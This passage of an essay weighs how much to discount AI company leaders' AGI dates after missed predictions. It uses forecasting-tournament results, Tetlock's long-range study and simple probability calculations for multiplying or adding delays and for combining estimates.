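The odds of 14 to 1 also require the three outcomes to be independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one common cause, such as how quickly agents learn to handle long tasks, decides all three claims together. Otherwise they are independent. A calibrated leader then misses all three about 20% of the time, compared with 4% if the claims were fully independent. An over-optimistic leader misses all three about 73% of the time. The odds fall from 14 to 1 to less than 4 to 1:

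(0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.85³) ÷ (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.35³) ≈ 3.7

If a common cause always decided all three, the misses would count as one, at 2.4 to 1.

The real misses have this problem, because those by Amodei, Musk and Clinton all depended partly on how well AI could work by itself in 2025 and early 2026. They also came from three different people, so combining them tests whether leaders as a group are over-optimistic more than whether any one of them is. Individually, Amodei has one clear miss and Altman has one clear hit. If each meant that his prediction was 65% likely to come true, the probability of over-optimism would be 71% for Amodei and 19% for Altman. Altman's figure would rise to 36% if a grader marked his claim about agents as a miss instead of a partial hit.

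There may also be a third theory. OpenAI expected significant discoveries in 2028, but its models made one in 2026, which suggests that some forecasters make large errors in both directions. The right correction for them is a wider range of dates, not necessarily a later date on average.

### Multiplying the wait or adding a delay

To correct a date, we also need to know how errors grow with distance. In March 2025, when Anthropic said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, early 2027 was about 24 months away. Two simple corrections give very different results:

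| Correction | Wait from March 2025 | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a slip factor of 1 to 3 | 24 to 72 months | Early 2027 to early 2031 |
| Add a delay of up to 12 months | 24 to 36 months | Early 2027 to early 2028 |

Todd's rule that a leader's "six months" meant six to 18 months is consistent with either tripling the predicted time or adding 12 months to it. Both corrections turn six months into 18, so we can't use claims about the next six months to choose between them.

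Multiplying the predicted time to AGI makes sense if leaders overestimate the speed of progress. A driver who expects to average 60 miles an hour but manages only 30 will take twice as long as he planned, so he will be later on longer journeys. Adding a fixed delay makes sense if leaders get the speed right but misjudge the starting point or forget a step. A driver who spends half an hour looking for his keys will be half an hour late however far he is going.

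Lifland and Kokotajlo used multiplication to correct their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026 they estimated that real progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace, which would move that period to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The July estimate of 75% would move it to roughly August 2027 to December 2028. But they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and allowing for that moved the February dates later still, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up is evidence for earlier dates.

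They also found an error of the second kind. They had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, and their estimate for the end of that year was about the same as their original estimate for the scenario's start. That mistake alone would delay the scenario by less than a year, and the delay wouldn't grow. Amodei may have made a similar mistake about code if he treated the teams that used Claude most as typical of Anthropic.

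To choose between the corrections, we would need short and long claims by the same person about the same kind of event, and there are almost none. Amodei's prediction about code allowed six months and took 14 to 18, which fits either correction. Musk's claim about AI smarter than any human allowed 21 months. If AI still doesn't meet that standard on 1 January 2027, a delay of up to 12 months won't fit his record. The same goes for Hassabis if Isomorphic hasn't begun a drug trial by then. OpenAI's claim about significant discoveries had the longest wait in the table, 26 months, but it fits neither correction because the event came early.

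### Does accuracy carry over from short to long range?

Both corrections assume that errors in short-range forecasts help predict errors in long-range ones. Little direct evidence supports this, partly because old long-range forecasts are hard to grade. Open Philanthropy, a US foundation, found that many are too imprecise to assess. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if nobody still reliably measures what it predicted.

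The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity in 2022, partly to fill this gap. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions, of which 38 now have known outcomes. The institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on those 38 and compared the groups' estimates of risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

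Accurate forecasters therefore did not favour any particular view of the long-term risks. This doesn't show whether their long-term forecasts are better, because nobody will know the outcomes for decades. The short-term questions also covered many subjects, from bioweapons to renewable energy, so the accuracy scores don't measure skill at forecasting AI in particular.

People did not err in the same direction across subjects either. The superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal result it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. But superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. A leader's record on robotaxis or drug trials may therefore be a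 poor guide to their errors about AI models.

A much longer test gives more reason to trust a good short-term record. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) graded forecasts up to 25 years after Tetlock collected them in 1988 and 1997. He had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

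Experts on nuclear proliferation predicted it clearly better than the others did, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Their score worsened only from about 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25. Experts on borders had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), and errors about borders grew about 2.5 times as fast. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that accuracy seemed to fade more slowly for forecasters who were ahead early on.

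They had also suspected that experts would exaggerate the danger of proliferation because it made their field look important, but experts overestimated it less than other people did. When experts thought a country more likely than not to declare itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. That is mildly reassuring about company leaders, who have a similar reason to exaggerate, but they speak in public, while Tetlock had promised his forecasters anonymity.

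The study is small, and the forecasters had only about a minute for each country. They gave probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock had also chosen subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. The researchers expect accuracy to fade faster when the rate of change is unstable, as it has been in AI.

They also found that a good short-term record doesn't always help in judging long-term forecasts. In 1997 the proliferation experts gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, while the others gave it 13%. No such war occurred, so the experts scored better. But over 100 years the two groups gave almost the same estimates, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had been more accurate doesn't help with the longer forecast. Company leaders and outsiders disagree far more about AGI, and the leaders' dates are only a few years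 away, so their short-term records should be of some use.

### Arguments for a heavy discount

The missed predictions in the table all gave dates that were too early, and Marcus says that Musk's errors always favour his share price. If leaders consistently predict too early, moving all their dates later would make them more accurate. But leaders have sometimes been too cautious, as OpenAI was about discoveries. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath in September 2026 that a year earlier he had not thought "we would be on a short-term trajectory to superintelligence", but that he now thought it might happen. Marcus calls this a whopper because Altman had said 13 months earlier that GPT-5 could do anything a person with a PhD could. The two remarks are compatible, since superintelligence is a higher standard. Still, Altman's underestimate is weak evidence of caution, because he reported it only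 afterwards and gave no number.

Leaders also tend to push their dates back. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that Amodei had predicted something much like AGI in two to three years, and 20 months later was still saying two to three years. The commenter compared this with Musk, who had said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that full self-driving was about a year away.

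Musk's confidence about superhuman AI has also shifted. Earlier in 2025 he said it would come in 2026 "for sure" if it didn't come in 2025. By September, according to Axios' *Shield your eyes* (2025), he was saying only that it "might" arrive "as soon as next year", which was the same date with much less confidence. Four months later he again gave a firm deadline, this time the end of 2027.

Someone waiting for an unpredictable breakthrough could reasonably keep giving the same wait, so a date that moves isn't always a sign of bad forecasting. Amodei's wait has also shortened, by about one year in roughly three. In 2023 he was saying two to three years, and in June 2026 he thought powerful AI likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two. At that rate, a remaining wait of 18 months would take four and a half years, ending around the close of 2030. This estimate is very rough because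 it assumes that a few loosely worded remarks describe the same kind of AI, but it is close to the late end of the range that multiplication gives.

The strongest reason to trust leaders' AGI dates much less after missed deadlines is that some leaders don't admit their misses. Musk gives new dates without mentioning the old ones, and Amodei called his prediction about code "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Failing to admit a mistake suggests that the speaker hasn't looked for its cause, which makes the same error more likely to happen again. Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that he would give more weight to the views of people who expect powerful AI early if they made intermediate predictions and acknowledged the ones that failed. OpenAI should lose less trust on this count, because it said in advance that it might miss its research goals.

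### Arguments for a light discount

Most of the measured delays have been short. The AI-written share of merged code at Anthropic probably reached 90% within a year of Amodei's deadline, and ordinary people were using agents for errands weeks after the end of 2025. An error of a year hardly matters for deciding whether governments should prepare for AGI this decade, provided the delay stays fixed. But if delays grow in proportion to how far ahead the prediction was made, the same record implies that powerful AI could arrive as late as 2031.

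Leaders can also point out that outsiders made larger errors. Both superforecasters and AI experts underestimated benchmark results in the 2022 tournament, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the same result for a forecasting experiment that began in 2021. However, this is mainly a reason to move the outsiders' dates earlier, because a leader who made smaller errors may still be wrong by years.

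Another defence is that AGI dates rest on different reasoning from claims about code or agents. A leader could base an AGI date on trends in computing power and test scores, but guess about software engineering only when an interviewer asks. A wrong guess about code would then be little reason to doubt the AGI date.

This defence is weak for Anthropic. Greenblatt thought that powerful AI by early 2027 would almost certainly require AI to speed up AI research greatly, and coding is a large part of that research. If AI takes over coding later than Amodei expected, the faster research should start later too. By the same reasoning, Anthropic deserves credit for METR's finding that its progress had roughly doubled in speed, since its date requires that kind of acceleration.

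Even when the reasoning behind a near-term prediction is connected to the reasoning behind an AGI date, Greenblatt warned against reading too much into a failed intermediate prediction, because other evidence from the same period might be stronger. Someone who trusted Amodei less after his missed prediction in September 2025 and then ignored the 2026 advances in mathematics and coding would have settled on an AGI date that was too late.

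### Abilities, adoption and breadth

The discount should also depend on what a claim is about. Claims about what AI can do have mostly been more accurate than claims about how people use it. Altman's prediction of novel insights came true on time, and OpenAI's prediction of significant discoveries came true early. The predictions about code and AI employees, which depended on companies changing how they work, were late or probably late. Drug trials, which depend on much besides AI, were also late.

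Graders sometimes confuse how much code AI writes with how much it raises productivity. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger linked Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code to a study of how human review limits the gains from coding agents. That limit matters for predictions about software companies' productivity, but it doesn't affect whether AI wrote 90% of the code.

AGI dates are usually about what AI will be able to do, so a leader's record of predicting adoption too early should lower trust in them only a little. It should lower trust much more in predictions that AGI will transform the economy soon after it arrives. But each definition of AGI needs checking, because some include economic effects. In the survey that followed the 2022 tournament, AGI could mean either cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour or AI that changes the economy just as profoundly. AI can't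 meet the second definition until people use it.

Musk's first date for AI smarter than any human was also about ability, and it failed. The difference is breadth. A prediction that AI will make an important discovery comes true as soon as AI is good enough in one field, and mathematics was enough for OpenAI. A prediction that AI will outdo people at everything has to wait for the field where AI is weakest. Suppose there are ten fields, and AI has an independent 70% chance of mastering each by 2028. It is then almost certain to master at least one, but its chance of mastering all ten is under 3%:

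0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

Real fields are not independent. A better model usually improves in many of them at once, so the true gap would be smaller. But early success in mathematics still supports leaders' predictions about discoveries much more than it supports their AGI dates.

### What should replace a discounted date?

Discounting a leader's date means giving more weight to some other estimate, and the older outside estimates also have problems. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" in 2060, and the median forecast from nine AI experts was 2046. To count as advanced AI, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test designed to expose it, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old Atari game.

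Hadshar notes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that there is little evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to technical subjects or distant dates. Some of their answers were also inconsistent. They gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100, even though the second period includes the first. Someone who replaces a leader's early date with 2060 may end up with a larger error in the opposite direction.

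A better method is to combine the probabilities and let the leader's record set the weights. Suppose a leader's view, already corrected for delay, gives AGI a 60% chance by the end of 2030, while an outside panel gives it 10%. With equal weights, the combined chance is 35%. If a miss cuts the weight on the leader from 50% to 29%, as in the earlier example, the chance falls to about 25%:

(0.29 × 0.60) + (0.71 × 0.10) ≈ 0.25

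One missed deadline noticeably lowers the estimated chance of AGI by 2030, but that chance remains far too large to ignore. Averaging the leader's date with the panel's would hide this. If the leader said 2029 and the panel said 2050, the average would be about 2040, a year that neither thinks especially likely.

The outside estimate should also be recent and come from people who follow the evidence closely. In late 2025 Greenblatt thought AI at least as capable as Anthropic's powerful AI was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. He added that if AI progressed as fast through June 2026 as Anthropic's date required, he would give powerful AI a 25% chance by mid-2028 and a 50% chance by the start of 2031. Progress was faster than he had expected but probably slower than Anthropic's date required, so his forecasts imply a median between 2031 and 2035. The forecasts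 that Lifland and his colleagues published in November 2026 were even earlier. These estimates differ by years, but they are all much closer to the leaders' dates than to 2060.

Judging more accurately how much weight to give leaders' AGI dates will require better forecasting records. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a score for each type of forecaster. It calls applying such track records to distant questions an open problem. Tetlock and colleagues propose that people who disagree should also say in advance how much each result would change their minds.

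Suppose a leader gives a 50% chance that agents will complete most week-long tasks at three named companies by the end of 2027, and a sceptic gives it 10%. If it happens, the evidence favours the leader by 5 to 1. If it doesn't, it favours the sceptic by only 1.8 to 1:

0.90 ÷ 0.50 = 1.8
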